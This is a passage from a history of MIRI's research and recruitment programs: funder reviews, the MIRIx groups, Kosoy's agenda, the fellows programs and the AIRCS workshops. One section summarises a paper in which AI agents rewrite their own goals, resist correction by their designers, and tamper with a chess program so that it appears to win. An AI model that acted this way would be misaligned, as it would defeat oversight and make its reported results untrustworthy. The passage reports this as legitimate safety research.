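While MIRI was finishing this theory, Open Philanthropy was evaluating the quality of MIRI's research. It asked for MIRI's five best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty. Garrabrant was the first author of two of the papers, one on inductive coherence and one on the harder Benford problem, and the last item was logical induction, which was still unpublished. The review therefore largely assessed what MIRI had gained by hiring him.

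Open Philanthropy had two of its technical advisers read each of the four papers, and it commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Everyone involved at Open Philanthropy then met for a day to compare impressions. Logical induction got less scrutiny than the rest because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Dewey and Paul Christiano heard a presentation on it and reviewed it, but no outside expert reviewed it.

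Reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on systems that trust one another, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the overall output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The comparison seems a little unfair, because a student in an established field can start from problems that others have already made precise, and much of MIRI's work had been to make its problems precise.

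The advisers also generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They agreed most strongly that the research was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This is the more serious criticism, and it looks stronger now because deep learning has advanced so much since then. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

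Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers, but settled on $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant so far. The decision was based more on MIRI's early work on aligning AI, the chance that its research would turn out better than it looked, and the shortage of people qualified to judge that research than on the reviewed papers. Open Philanthropy also thought that supporting MIRI would bring more technical people into AI safety without drawing many away from places where they could do more good.

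Christiano, Dewey and Jacob Steinhardt, another of the advisers, had attended MIRI's April 2013 workshop. MIRI's early workshops had helped produce some of the few people who knew its work well enough to criticize it.

### Soares's reply

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted much of this and agreed that neither of Garrabrant's two papers was very compelling on its own. The papers interested MIRI because each solved half of the problem in a way that seemed to rule out solving the other half, and because trying to combine them had led to logical induction. This was a reasonable answer, but reviewers who had only the two papers could hardly have guessed it.

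He also conceded some technical points. One reviewer found gaps in the main proof of the paper on the harder Benford problem, and Taylor posted clarifications. The same reviewer asked why MIRI had not used a standard method that gives more weight to whichever predictors have done well so far. Soares replied that the paper contains an example in which this method fails. In that example, results arrive late, and many can depend on a single coin toss. By the end of such a run, the method assigns a probability close to 100 percent to the next result matching the coin, although it should still assign 50 percent.

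Another reviewer called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general area. Soares said MIRI chose its problems partly because they did not suit the usual methods. It expected that some deep problems would be fairly easy for people willing to try unusual approaches, and that academics would solve the rest.

One of the advisers objected to studying what happens in the limit, and wanted to know whether a given system was behaving sensibly now. The adviser's example of useful research was a recent correction to Q-learning, a common way of training AI systems by reward. The original method systematically overestimates future reward, and the correction fixed this and improved performance. Soares also thought this was good work, but expected other people to do it without MIRI.

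The underlying disagreement was about AI. Soares thought that an advanced system would be very hard to make safe without understanding the principles by which it reasons, and that basic research might change which kind of system people build first. The advisers were less convinced of both claims. If they were right, even a complete theory of logical uncertainty would do little for safety. Logical induction could therefore answer the complaint that MIRI was making slow progress, but critics could still object that it was working on the wrong problems.

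### One enthusiastic reader

MIRI published *Logical Induction* in September 2016, a week or so after announcing the grant. In his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it a "major 130-page paper" and noted that it addressed a question his readers had raised repeatedly. LessWrong's *Logical Induction* page lists an intuitive guide from 2021 and an introduction for software engineers from the end of 2022, so people were evidently still interested in the idea but did not find it easy to understand.

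Open Philanthropy had said it would probably reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but it increased its support after one. In 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times its previous annual support, and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy said the main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. It had not previously found a comparable researcher who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

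Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a grant on the basis of one review alone. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. It was still skeptical of most of its advisers' arguments, but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. In February 2019 it recommended another $2,652,500 over two years.

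## The other MIRIx groups, 2014 to 2024

MIRI asked very little of the study groups that followed the one in Los Angeles. Under the terms it announced in May 2014, mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers could apply for funding and organize whatever they liked. MIRI reimbursed their expenses and gave them tips on organizing. It also offered some groups a research fellow, in person or over Skype, to give tutorials at the first meeting and answer questions. MIRI hoped the groups would increase interest in AI safety and help it find people to invite to its workshops or hire.

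By March 2015, MIRI counted 14 active groups. About 85 people, roughly six per group, had attended at least one MIRIx workshop. MIRI's own workshops had drawn only 35 people in 2013, but most of them stayed for a week, while some of the 85 may have come for a single evening. The program had become enough work that MIRI paid a participant, James Cook, to help run it. MIRI also paid some members for part-time research and invited promising ones to its 2015 summer workshops.

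MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015. If there were still about 14 groups, they averaged two or three sponsored events each, far fewer than the monthly meetings planned in Los Angeles. Some groups probably also met without asking for money.

MIRI's last list has 15 groups: five in the United States, two in England, four elsewhere in Europe, and one each in Vancouver, Canberra, Kagoshima and Tel Aviv. Sam Eisenstat's group in Waterloo is missing from it. The list still gives Tom Everitt as the contact for Canberra, although Everitt was a research scientist at DeepMind by 2024, so it probably doesn't show which groups were still meeting.

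Some of these events were not for beginners. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hosted a MIRIx workshop on what the technical agenda for AI safety should contain. The participants included Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano, Daniel Dewey and the philosopher Toby Ord. MIRI hardly needed help finding these people, so an event like this could help with research but not recruitment.

### Two papers from Canberra

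The Canberra group also had an experienced researcher, Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, who had devised AIXI. At a MIRIx workshop there, Hutter, Everitt and Jan Leike began to study how an agent inside its world should plan a series of decisions.

Causal decision theory has a rival called evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own action as evidence about the world. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, assume that some hidden fact s influences both what the agent does and what happens to it. To find the probability of an outcome e after an action a, the agent adds up one of these products over every possible s:

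Evidential: P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

Causal: P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The two differ only in the last factor. An evidential agent revises its belief about the hidden fact based on what it is about to do, and a causal agent does not.

Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite. The evidential agent therefore refuses, although petting can't infect anyone. The causal agent pets it. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent does worse. It can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. The causal agent takes both because its choice can no longer affect what the boxes contain, and it usually finds the closed box empty.

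Earlier work had dealt with single decisions. When an evidential agent makes several in a row, it can treat either its next action alone or its whole plan as evidence. Everitt and colleagues show the difference with an example in which the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, before the agent knows whether it will meet a kitten. An agent that considers only its next action goes to the doctor. An agent that considers its whole plan notices that it would refuse to pet a kitten if it met one, concludes that it is probably healthy, and saves the fee. Causal decision theory has only one version, because a causal agent never treats its own actions as evidence.

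Everitt and colleagues programmed all three agents and judged them by the utility they obtained. The causal agent did badly in variations of Newcomb's problem and the evidential agents did badly with the kitten, so they concluded that neither theory was the final answer. They conceded that their model leaves out the logical connection between an agent and an exact copy of it, a connection that was one of the main reasons for MIRI's interest in decision theory.

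The other paper, which also grew out of a MIRIx workshop, is about whether an agent that can rewrite its own goals would want to. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of an AI that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug through which it can also type a command that replaces its goal of winning with one that gives full marks to everything. They distinguish three kinds of agent:

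| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a change would affect its later choices? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whatever goals it will have by then | No | Gives itself the easy goal |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | No | Is indifferent, and may change itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Yes | Makes only essentially harmless changes |

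The result for the hedonistic agent follows from a short calculation. Say it can score at most 1 at each step and values each later step γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. Once everything scores 1, its total is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

No plan could score higher, so typing the command is optimal. The realistic agent judges the command by how many games it would win afterwards. A future self that valued every move equally would play badly, so the agent leaves its goals alone. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal plan avoids self-modification. Everitt and colleagues proved the more reassuring result that a realistic agent will be safe in this way whichever optimal plan it follows.

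These agents avoid the Löbian obstacle because they don't have to prove that their successors are trustworthy. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agents know what every modification would do and can find the best plan, which no real agent could do. They acknowledge the first assumption and hope that later work will relax it. They also point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal, and might still tamper with the chess program so that it always appeared to win.

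Six people seem to have taken part in that workshop, and four of them wrote the paper, so the group was very productive for its size. But MIRI can't take much credit for recruiting them. Hutter had been working on such agents for years, and Leike had attended the 2013 Oxford workshop. MIRI gave them a chance to work on questions close to its own. It also gained some ideas from them, since it mentioned Everitt's work on agents that tamper with their own rewards in its review of 2015, as one reason for optimism about building AI that people can correct.

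The Oxford group is harder to judge. Its contact, Vladimir Mikulik, later wrote a well-known paper with MIRI's interns, but no published research seems to have come out of the group's own meetings.

### Vanessa Kosoy's agenda

Vanessa Kosoy and Joshua Fox were the contacts for the Tel Aviv group. After the May 2015 workshop, Kosoy continued to live in Israel as a paid MIRI research associate. She later explained that MIRI funded her but did not employ her, and that she knew nothing of its internal operations or secrets. She could therefore keep posting her research when MIRI stopped publishing much of its own.

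It isn't clear whether Kosoy discovered these problems through the study group or started it because she already knew about them. Either way, the money seems to have mattered more than the meetings, since a group that met a few times a year could not have supported a research program that has lasted more than a decade.

She began with what she called optimal estimators, which are fast programs for estimating definite answers that would take far too long to calculate. An estimator is optimal if no other fast program has a noticeably smaller average squared error. This resembles logical induction, except that an estimator is compared with other estimators, while a logical inductor has to withstand traders. MIRI thought the work might also be useful in decision theory.

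Kosoy later developed a much broader program, the learning-theoretic agenda. MATS, a training program for alignment researchers where she has mentored, describes the agenda's aim as a mathematical account of general intelligence and of what it means for an AI to share someone's values. The agenda uses tools from computational learning theory, which studies how quickly a program can learn from experience, and algorithmic information theory, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

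Learning theorists often try to bound a program's regret, which is how much worse it does than if it had known the best policy from the start. If average regret per decision shrinks toward zero, the program is learning. A regret bound can also cap how much the program loses in its first thousand decisions, which logical induction could not do. This partly answers the Open Philanthropy adviser who objected to results that hold only in the limit.

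The standard results usually assume that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the program considers. An agent that is smaller than its world can't satisfy this assumption, because it has no room for a complete description. Kosoy's approach to this problem is called infra-Bayesianism. A hypothesis no longer has to assign a probability to everything. It can be a set of probability distributions, which fixes what the agent understands about the world and leaves the rest open. The agent then rates each policy π by the worst expected result that any distribution μ in the set H allows:

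V(π) = the minimum, over all μ in H, of the expected utility of π under μ.

Suppose a courier can drive around a river in 30 minutes or use a drawbridge, which takes 20 minutes if the bridge is down and 50 if it is up. The courier doesn't know how the operator decides when to raise the bridge, and doesn't need to, but knows that it is up between 10 and 60 percent of the time. The average trip over the bridge takes between 23 and 38 minutes. The worst average is slower than driving around, so the courier drives around. If experience shows that the bridge is never up more than 20 percent of the time, the worst average falls to 26 minutes, and the courier should start using the bridge.

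An agent like this can be too cautious. If the bridge is in fact up 10 percent of the time, the courier wastes seven minutes on every trip until the evidence improves. But the caution gives the agent a guarantee that does not depend on understanding everything around it, which is the kind one would want for an AI in a complicated world.

Kosoy hopes to use the theory to prove that a method of aligning AI works. Her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes a candidate called Physicalist Superimitation, under which an AI would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. The method is based on a version of infra-Bayesianism in which the agent is part of the physical world, like Emmy in *Embedded Agency*. It is still a hypothesis. Abram Demski, who had belonged to the MIRIx group in Los Angeles, and Daniel Filan, who had belonged to the one in Canberra, were among those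 who read a draft of the overview.

One argument for using so much mathematics is that discussions of AI otherwise turn into disputes about words. Will Petillo, introducing an interview with Kosoy, observed that anyone can join a philosophical discussion of whether AI systems have goals or would seek power, but that without precise terms the discussion becomes a clash of intuitions. A theorem with clear assumptions gives people something definite to disagree about. The assumptions may still not fit the AI systems that companies build, and no theorem about idealized agents can establish whether they do.

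### A small laboratory

Kosoy has found institutions for this work outside MIRI. She joined the board of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli charity directed by David Manheim. She used a grant from the FTX Future Fund's regranting program to advertise for a mathematician to work with her. Candidates could live almost anywhere but needed a record of proving original, nontrivial theorems. Unlike MIRI when it hired Soares, Kosoy wanted someone who was already a mathematician.

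By May 2026, Kosoy was research lead at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), director of AI research at ALTER, and a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel. All three positions involved the same research. She has stayed in agent foundations without ever being on MIRI's staff.

The agenda was still producing results in 2025, when Kosoy announced a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory in April and another, *Ambiguous Online Learning*, in June. Online learning is the branch of learning theory that studies programs that make predictions one at a time and get feedback as they go. Both subjects are close enough to ordinary learning theory that researchers with no interest in AI safety could follow the work, which MIRI had hoped for since 2013 but seldom achieved.

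However, the laboratory remains tiny. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal on the funding website Manifund, Kosoy asked for money to hire its third researcher. Manifund lists the appeal as having raised nothing. In February 2025 she also asked whether people would be interested in a mentorship program on the research agenda. Two researchers can go on proving theorems, but they will struggle to turn them into a tested method of alignment before companies build the systems it is meant for. Open Philanthropy's advisers made much the same objection to MIRI in 2016.

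### How to run a study group

In early 2019 MIRI wrote the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, mainly for MIRIx organizers, to record what it had learned about small research groups. The guide compares alignment to an iron cube one meter on each side. Lifting the cube would take about 150 people, but only about ten can stand around it. MIRI wanted the groups to make room for more people to work on alignment, and did not want its own researchers to decide which questions everyone else could work on.

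The guide's main advice is to start research before feeling ready. MIRI thought that people who planned to study first and contribute later would never finish studying, since there is always more to read. It told groups to begin by listing what confused them. Anyone with nothing to list should announce that they must therefore know how to solve the whole problem, then explain the solution until they got stuck. The group should choose the question that seemed most interesting and try to turn vague claims into statements that were definitely true or false. MIRI recommended spending less than half of all meetings, and ideally less than a third, on existing material.

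MIRI's own history supports this only in part. Garrabrant and Demski worked this way in Los Angeles with good results. But Soares began with textbooks, and participants in one 2013 workshop ran into trouble because they didn't know the earlier literature. The advice probably suits people who already know enough mathematics to notice when an idea has failed. Beginners could spend an afternoon on a question that somebody answered decades ago.

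MIRI's practical advice was more specific. An organizer should first try doing research with one or two other people, and invite three to six more only once that is going well. The founders should choose a time that suits them, because a group that tries to accommodate everyone may never settle on a schedule. Meetings can be weekly or monthly and last anywhere from an hour to a day. At the first large meeting, the group should elect a president, who may have little to do but can settle arguments about what to do next. People then split up to work on different questions for 45 minutes, come back to compare notes, take a break and start again. MIRI also asked organizers to set the snack budget by considering what a 15 percent improvement in everyone's thinking would be worth.

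MIRI had found that conversations went best when two people did most of the talking. One tries to express an idea, and the other tries to understand it by restating it, writing it out formally, or looking for a second interpretation. The listener should wait until the idea is clear before trying hard to find flaws in it, because half-formed ideas are usually wrong in some way and early criticism can easily kill a good one. Everybody else should speak less than a tenth of the time, mostly to help when the two misunderstand each other.

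Many of the failures MIRI warned about were social. An organizer too embarrassed to turn anyone away can ruin the group, so MIRI advised distinguishing guests from full members and letting a few people decide on membership without giving reasons. It also advised adding new members one or two at a time. New members need to see from the start how the group works, but will leave later if they never get a say in it. MIRI suggested giving people gradually larger tasks, as a martial arts school does, because members feel little loyalty to a group that asks nothing of them. University groups also need younger students who can take over when the older ones graduate.

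MIRI called these ideas "half-baked" and told readers to work out their own versions. It gave no figures on which groups had lasted, so the guide is best read as the experience of people who had watched a number of groups. A LessWrong reviewer called it a great tutorial on running a research group. The reviewer's main complaint was that MIRI had presented it as advice about alignment when it would help almost any intellectual community.

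### Late starts and the end of the program

When it announced the guide, MIRI reported that several groups were becoming more active. Daniel Hermann was starting one at the University of California, Irvine, and the organizers in Vancouver were looking for more people. The Seattle group was "in the process of restarting", so it had presumably stopped meeting or nearly stopped. The Irvine group does not appear on MIRI's last list. Unfortunately, groups that faded do not seem to have left public accounts of what went wrong. Such accounts would have been a good test of the guide's advice.

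*Insufficient Values* (Jozdien, Abraham and Francis, 2021) is a first-hand account of a session of a college group that Jozdien had begun running in April 2021, a year after first applying to MIRI. Most of the members were very new to the subject. They discussed coherent extrapolated volition, an old proposal of Yudkowsky's under which an AI would do what people would agree on if they knew everything the AI knew. They worried that people's values contain contradictions, so an AI that did exactly what its makers intended could still go wrong when it had to resolve those contradictions.

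The group hesitated to post this argument because they suspected that somebody had already dealt with it, and to some extent somebody had. One reader explained that most recent proposals were for AI that carries out specific tasks and leaves people in control. Another replied that coherent extrapolated volition was meant for a later AI, and that MIRI was worried about surviving the first. After thinking it over, Jozdien agreed that the argument was weaker than it had seemed. The group had followed its own question and written up the result, which is roughly what the field guide recommends. The members learned where their question stood in the field from strangers on a forum, rather than from a MIRI researcher at their first meeting.

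MIRI discontinued MIRIx in 2024. It also closed its agent foundations team that year, so the groups no longer had a team to supply with workshop guests and new researchers.

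## The summer fellows programs and later recruitment workshops, 2015 to 2020

The MIRIx groups mostly had to teach themselves, but in July 2015 MIRI and CFAR brought newcomers together with teachers for three weeks, in the first of five summer fellows programs. CFAR ran this first program for MIRI and planned it at short notice. The organizers had considered waiting a year because most people had already made summer plans. They announced the program on the condition that they found at least 14 good participants, but soon dropped that condition.

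The program was free for anyone invited, and the organizers offered help with travel costs to people who badly needed it. Applicants signed up online for an admissions interview. The organizers wanted mathematical talent and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. They expected participants to have very different backgrounds, and planned to have them teach one another and to split them into groups where necessary. When a reader suggested that the better candidates would already be busy in July, an organizer replied that the applications were good in quality as well as number. The organizer also thought the program would have been impossible a year earlier, because many of the mathematicians applying would have been harder to interest in AI risk.

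CFAR advertised the program as training in four skills, and still did so three years later. The first three skills listed in *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2018) were CFAR's own reasoning techniques, clear thinking about philosophically confusing subjects (as taught in the Sequences), and forecasting of both AI and attempts to align it. Only the fourth was technical research, for which MIRI gave crash courses in logical uncertainty, decision theory and how agents can reason about themselves.

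In 2016 MIRI credited the first program with one full-time and two part-time researchers, without naming them. The full-time researcher was probably Garrabrant. He was already a MIRI contractor, so MIRI did not discover him through the program, but it gave him three weeks to work on logical uncertainty among people who cared about it.

### Sixteen days in June

The second program, in June 2016, lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, including startup founders, undergraduates and assistant professors. MIRI's outline covers 14 of those days, and participants may have spent the other two arriving and leaving.

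| Days | Activity |
|---|---|
| 4 | CFAR retreat |
| 1 | Rest |
| 2 | Course on MIRI's research agenda |
| 3 | Joint work on research topics, much as at a MIRI workshop |
| 1 | Rest |
| 3 | Forecasting practice, talks with MIRI researchers, security mindset, plans for later research |

The forecasting practice followed the methods of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has people assign numerical probabilities to future events and then checks their accuracy. Security mindset is the habit of asking how a system could fail if someone were trying to break it.

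Participants therefore spent more days on CFAR's techniques than on research. MIRI said the programs' main purpose was to give computer scientists new problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions, and that finding future staff was a useful but secondary result. Three days was also a rather short time in which to judge a stranger's research, given that the newcomers of 2013 had spent most of a week on research.

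### Why teach reasoning to mathematicians?

MIRI's appeal to donors at the end of 2019 gives the best explanation of the CFAR classes. MIRI (2019) asked readers to imagine a world without calculus, and to consider which habits would give a group of friends the best chance of inventing it, or even of noticing that something was missing. MIRI thought AI alignment was in a similar state. If the basic concepts do not exist yet, nobody can learn them from a textbook, and a capable mathematician may spend months proving theorems about the wrong thing.

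CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) promised practice in noticing "where the dots don't actually connect" and in asking why one believes what one does. MIRI called this work deconfusion. Soares described researchers struggling for hours with three seemingly unrelated problems, then realizing that order theory, a branch of mathematics about how things can be ranked, was the right tool for all of them.

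This is a plausible account of how new mathematics begins. Garrabrant had two halves of a theory that seemed incompatible until he thought of a gambler. But it is much less clear that a four-day retreat makes such moments more likely. MIRI and CFAR do not seem to have compared their participants with similar people who had taken only the mathematics, so the case for the retreat rests on the organizers' impressions. Many applicants had probably read the Sequences and so would have arrived with some of these habits, or at least a liking for them.

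### More applicants

CFAR and MIRI renamed the program the AI Summer Fellows Program for 2017 and 2018, then returned to the old name. The announcement *AI Summer Fellows Program* described a free program in September 2017 with the same mix of CFAR classes and joint research.

| Year | Dates | Places | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Three weeks in July | At least 14 sought | Unknown |
| 2016 | 16 days in June | 14 | Unknown |
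| 2017 | September 8–25 | 20 | 50 |
| 2018 | June 27–July 14 | 30 | More than 170 |
| 2019 | August 9–24 | Unknown | Unknown |

The program had places for two in five applicants in 2017 and about one in six in 2018, even though the organizers had increased the number of places beyond the 20 to 24 first announced. MIRI interviewed the finalists. A reader of the 2018 announcement regretted that the program clashed with three large AI conferences. The organizers replied that they had planned around university terms and staff availability, and would consider the conferences next time. Machine learning researchers were evidently not yet their main intended audience.

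According to MIRI (2018), the 2018 program was more mathematical than the one before it, got further into alignment problems, and started more collaborations. It ended with a burst of blogging, including a post titled *Agents That Learn From Human Behavior Can't Learn Human Values That Humans Haven't Learned Yet*. As the title suggests, an AI that works out what people want by watching them will also copy whatever they are still wrong about.

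By 2019 the organizers had a set timetable, with applications closing at the end of March, interviews for finalists in the first half of April, and the program in August. In MIRI's *MSFP 2019 participant application* (2019), the organizers said they wanted a sense of each applicant "as a person and as a thinker", and they made many of the questions optional. The four skills had also changed slightly. According to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, participants would now learn about the main disagreements among leading AI safety researchers, and why different questions seem urgent under different assumptions. The program was still for people interested in the problems of *Embedded Agency*, and it ended with a day of writing. MIRI considered a shorter version for 2020, but there was no sixth program.

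### Interns

MIRI also began to take on research interns. Six of them spent ten weeks in Berkeley from June to August 2018, attended the fellows program, and met interns from the Center for Human-Compatible AI for a weekend. Most of their research was on how an agent can approve successors built like itself, a problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had introduced in 2013. Some interns built on Demski's work in decision theory. They also wrote up early research on subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole.

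An internship let MIRI watch a person do research for ten weeks, far longer than any workshop. *2018 in review* (2019) reports that MIRI spent about $170,000 on nine interns that year, or about $19,000 each for an average stay of two and a half months, while a small workshop had cost about $5,000 in 2013. MIRI wanted to hire three of the nine and had made formal offers to two. One of the summer interns, Evan Hubinger, joined the staff in 2019.

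Part of the money went on higher wages for interns with engineering skills, who had other offers and whom MIRI increasingly wanted.

### From theorists to engineers

In 2017 MIRI started a new line of research that required building software, which it later abandoned. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI December 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that MIRI had hired the first members of an engineering team and planned to double its research staff over the next two years. MIRI said that the new work gained more from a large team than its older research did, and called for skills that were "a lot easier to hire for". In a fundraising post, MIRI (2018) said it was now trying to recruit from a much wider pool of engineers and computer scientists. In 2013 it had chosen mathematics partly because technical problems attracted able people, but by 2018 too few of them had come.

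The new staff had varied backgrounds. Buck Shlegeris had been the first employee of Triplebyte, a company that tests programmers for employers, and he soon took charge of much of MIRI's recruiting. Ben Weinstein-Raun had worked on self-driving cars. Jeremy Schlatter had worked at Google and at OpenAI, where he contributed to a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Edward Kmett maintained many of the standard libraries for the programming language Haskell and was well known among its users.

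Kmett's hiring shows that MIRI still valued theory. Much of MIRI's software was in Haskell, a functional language in which programs are built from functions in roughly the mathematical sense. Haskell users tend to like logic and abstract algebra. Kmett's own project was to develop programming languages that run fast and also let people prove things about their programs. MIRI was therefore looking for engineers who thought somewhat like mathematicians, a much smaller group than engineers in general.

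By December 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff in two years and a ninth was due to start in February, which brought it very close to its target of ten additions. The ninth would bring the team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. Of the four newest recruits, one was finishing a mathematics degree and another had studied physics and philosophy. The other two, Hubinger and Schlatter, had worked as software engineers. Only Hubinger's research was close to agent foundations.

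A smaller scheme supported people who were not ready to apply. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to pay skilled people for three to six months while they retrained for alignment research. Shlegeris chose them without a formal application process. MIRI spent $54,000 on two grants in 2018, and one of the recipients, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. That outcome was a cheap success under the third meaning of "stayed" (in AI alignment or something near it), but it did nothing for agent foundations.

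### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

MIRI found most of its engineers through a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which it ran with CFAR from February 2018. There were eight that year and eight in 2019, usually with about 15 participants. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days of talks, classes and walks at a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the California coast. MIRI paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world. It mostly invited people from groups whose style of thinking it liked, such as functional programmers.

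By the end of 2019, MIRI was drawing most of its hires and job trials from these workshops. From the 2018 participants it had gained one full-time employee, evidently Weinstein-Raun, and four interns. Several more had joined other AI safety organizations. MIRI also counted about ten with good prospects of joining its staff within a year. Its research staff grew by about five between that review and December 2019, so probably no more than half of the ten joined.

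The eight workshops of 2018 had room for roughly 120 people and yielded one employee and four interns. This was a lower yield than that of the early workshops for mathematicians, as five of the 31 newcomers of 2013 were on MIRI's staff by the end of 2015. The two programs are not quite comparable, because AIRCS participants had often never thought about AI risk before, and MIRI hoped that many would go to other organizations. Open Philanthropy (2019) listed the computer science workshops, the fellows program and the internships among the activities it expected its new grant to support.

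### A rejected applicant

In *AIRCS Workshop*, a participant named Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher from France who had worked on logic and automata, describes applying for an internship after Yudkowsky shared a post by Shlegeris in February 2019. Shlegeris had urged every software engineer in the effective altruism movement to apply if they could imagine wanting the job. Arthur was not a software engineer and not quite an effective altruist, but he applied anyway and left the decision to MIRI.

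He took an easy online quiz and then had two hour-long calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first, he said he was not convinced MIRI's work mattered, and noted that MIRI had an incentive to be persuasive whether or not it was right. He assumed this would end his application, but MIRI tested his knowledge of programming and computer science and set him a two-day programming task, paid at a rate that earned him more in two hours than a French doctoral student made in a day. It also invited him to an AIRCS workshop before making a decision.

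The discussions at the workshop varied widely in level, since one participant was writing a doctoral thesis on AI safety and others had come out of curiosity. In one talk, Shlegeris compared the computing power of machines with an estimate of what brains and evolution had used, and asked the audience what was wrong with the argument. Arthur thought nearly all of it was wrong, because enough computing power does not make a program work and someone still has to know what to write. He kept asking the staff why they put the chance of disaster as high as two percent. He concluded that their answers depended on expecting research to keep progressing, whereas he doubted that companies or universities would pay for the fundamental discoveries he thought necessary.

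Much of the time went to CFAR's classes and to circling, an exercise in which people sit together and try to describe what they are feeling at that moment. There were two small circles and one long one with everybody. Another participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI. Arthur trusted that the point would become clear, but it never really did.

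The exercises were also awkward for him because CFAR's instructors asked participants to work on a personal problem. His main problem was that he needed a job, and the instructors teaching him to solve it might be asked for their opinion of him. He told Shlegeris that this made the workshop hard to enjoy. A few days after it ended, he learned that MIRI would not take his application further.

Shlegeris replied to the post that the workshop had indeed made the difference. He had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in immediately, but invited him because he was very able and it would have been excellent if it had worked out. He agreed that mixing a workshop with a job application was awkward and wished he knew how to do it better. Anna Salamon of CFAR added that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program. She considered it a good outcome both when people came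 back several times over the years as they learned the subject, as some did, and when they realized it was not for them.

One rejected applicant is not a fair sample, and Arthur himself said that the rejection had probably colored his account. A commenter thought most participants found the workshops strongly positive and worried less about being judged than he did. Arthur also praised the staff for taking care that the subject didn't overwhelm anyone. Still, he went to California partly to find out what he would do at MIRI and came home without knowing, which points to a real weakness.

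MIRI could hardly have told him, because by then it kept most of its new research confidential. In 2013 Fallenstein and Soares had worked on open problems with their future colleagues, so each side could see what the other was like to work with. The AIRCS staff could not have visitors work on the confidential research, so they had to judge them by conversation, programming tests and how they thought about AI risk. Visitors had to decide whether they wanted the job without anyone being able to describe it to them.

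Kmett, who had already attended eight to ten of the workshops, said in another reply that he went partly to learn how to talk about AI safety to functional programmers, among whom he had a reputation to protect. He had enjoyed meeting Arthur, whose expertise in logic and automata was exactly what he needed at the time.

### CFAR as a hiring ground

AIRCS changed CFAR as well. Between 2015 and 2018 most of CFAR's courses had little to do with MIRI, although it ran the fellows programs and its instructors watched for people who might want to get involved. A few CFAR staff then started AIRCS as a fairly independent project. MIRI paid the direct costs and lent some of its researchers, and AIRCS became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. In 2021 an outsider guessed that CFAR was about 60 percent a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last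 few years but no longer was.

CFAR brought MIRI things it lacked, such as experienced instructors, a venue, and many former students. The arrangement also had a drawback for CFAR. Its students came to learn to think more clearly, and they might reasonably have wondered whether CFAR had a view about what they should conclude.

MIRI had planned ten workshops for 2020, but the pandemic stopped them early that year. They did not resume, and Salamon said the main reason was that MIRI had ended the research programs it had been recruiting for. As of 2023, MIRI had no plans for more workshops.

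### *Risks from Learned Optimization*

The best-known work from these years was a machine learning paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Hubinger wrote with Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant. Hubinger was one of the 2018 interns, and MIRI described van Merwijk, Mikulik and Skalse as external collaborators. The interns worked on subsystem alignment that summer and all attended the fellows program, which MIRI praised for starting collaborations. Hubinger and the three external collaborators may well have met there, though MIRI did not say so. By that autumn their draft was far enough along for *Embedded Agency* to cite it as *The Inner Alignment Problem*.

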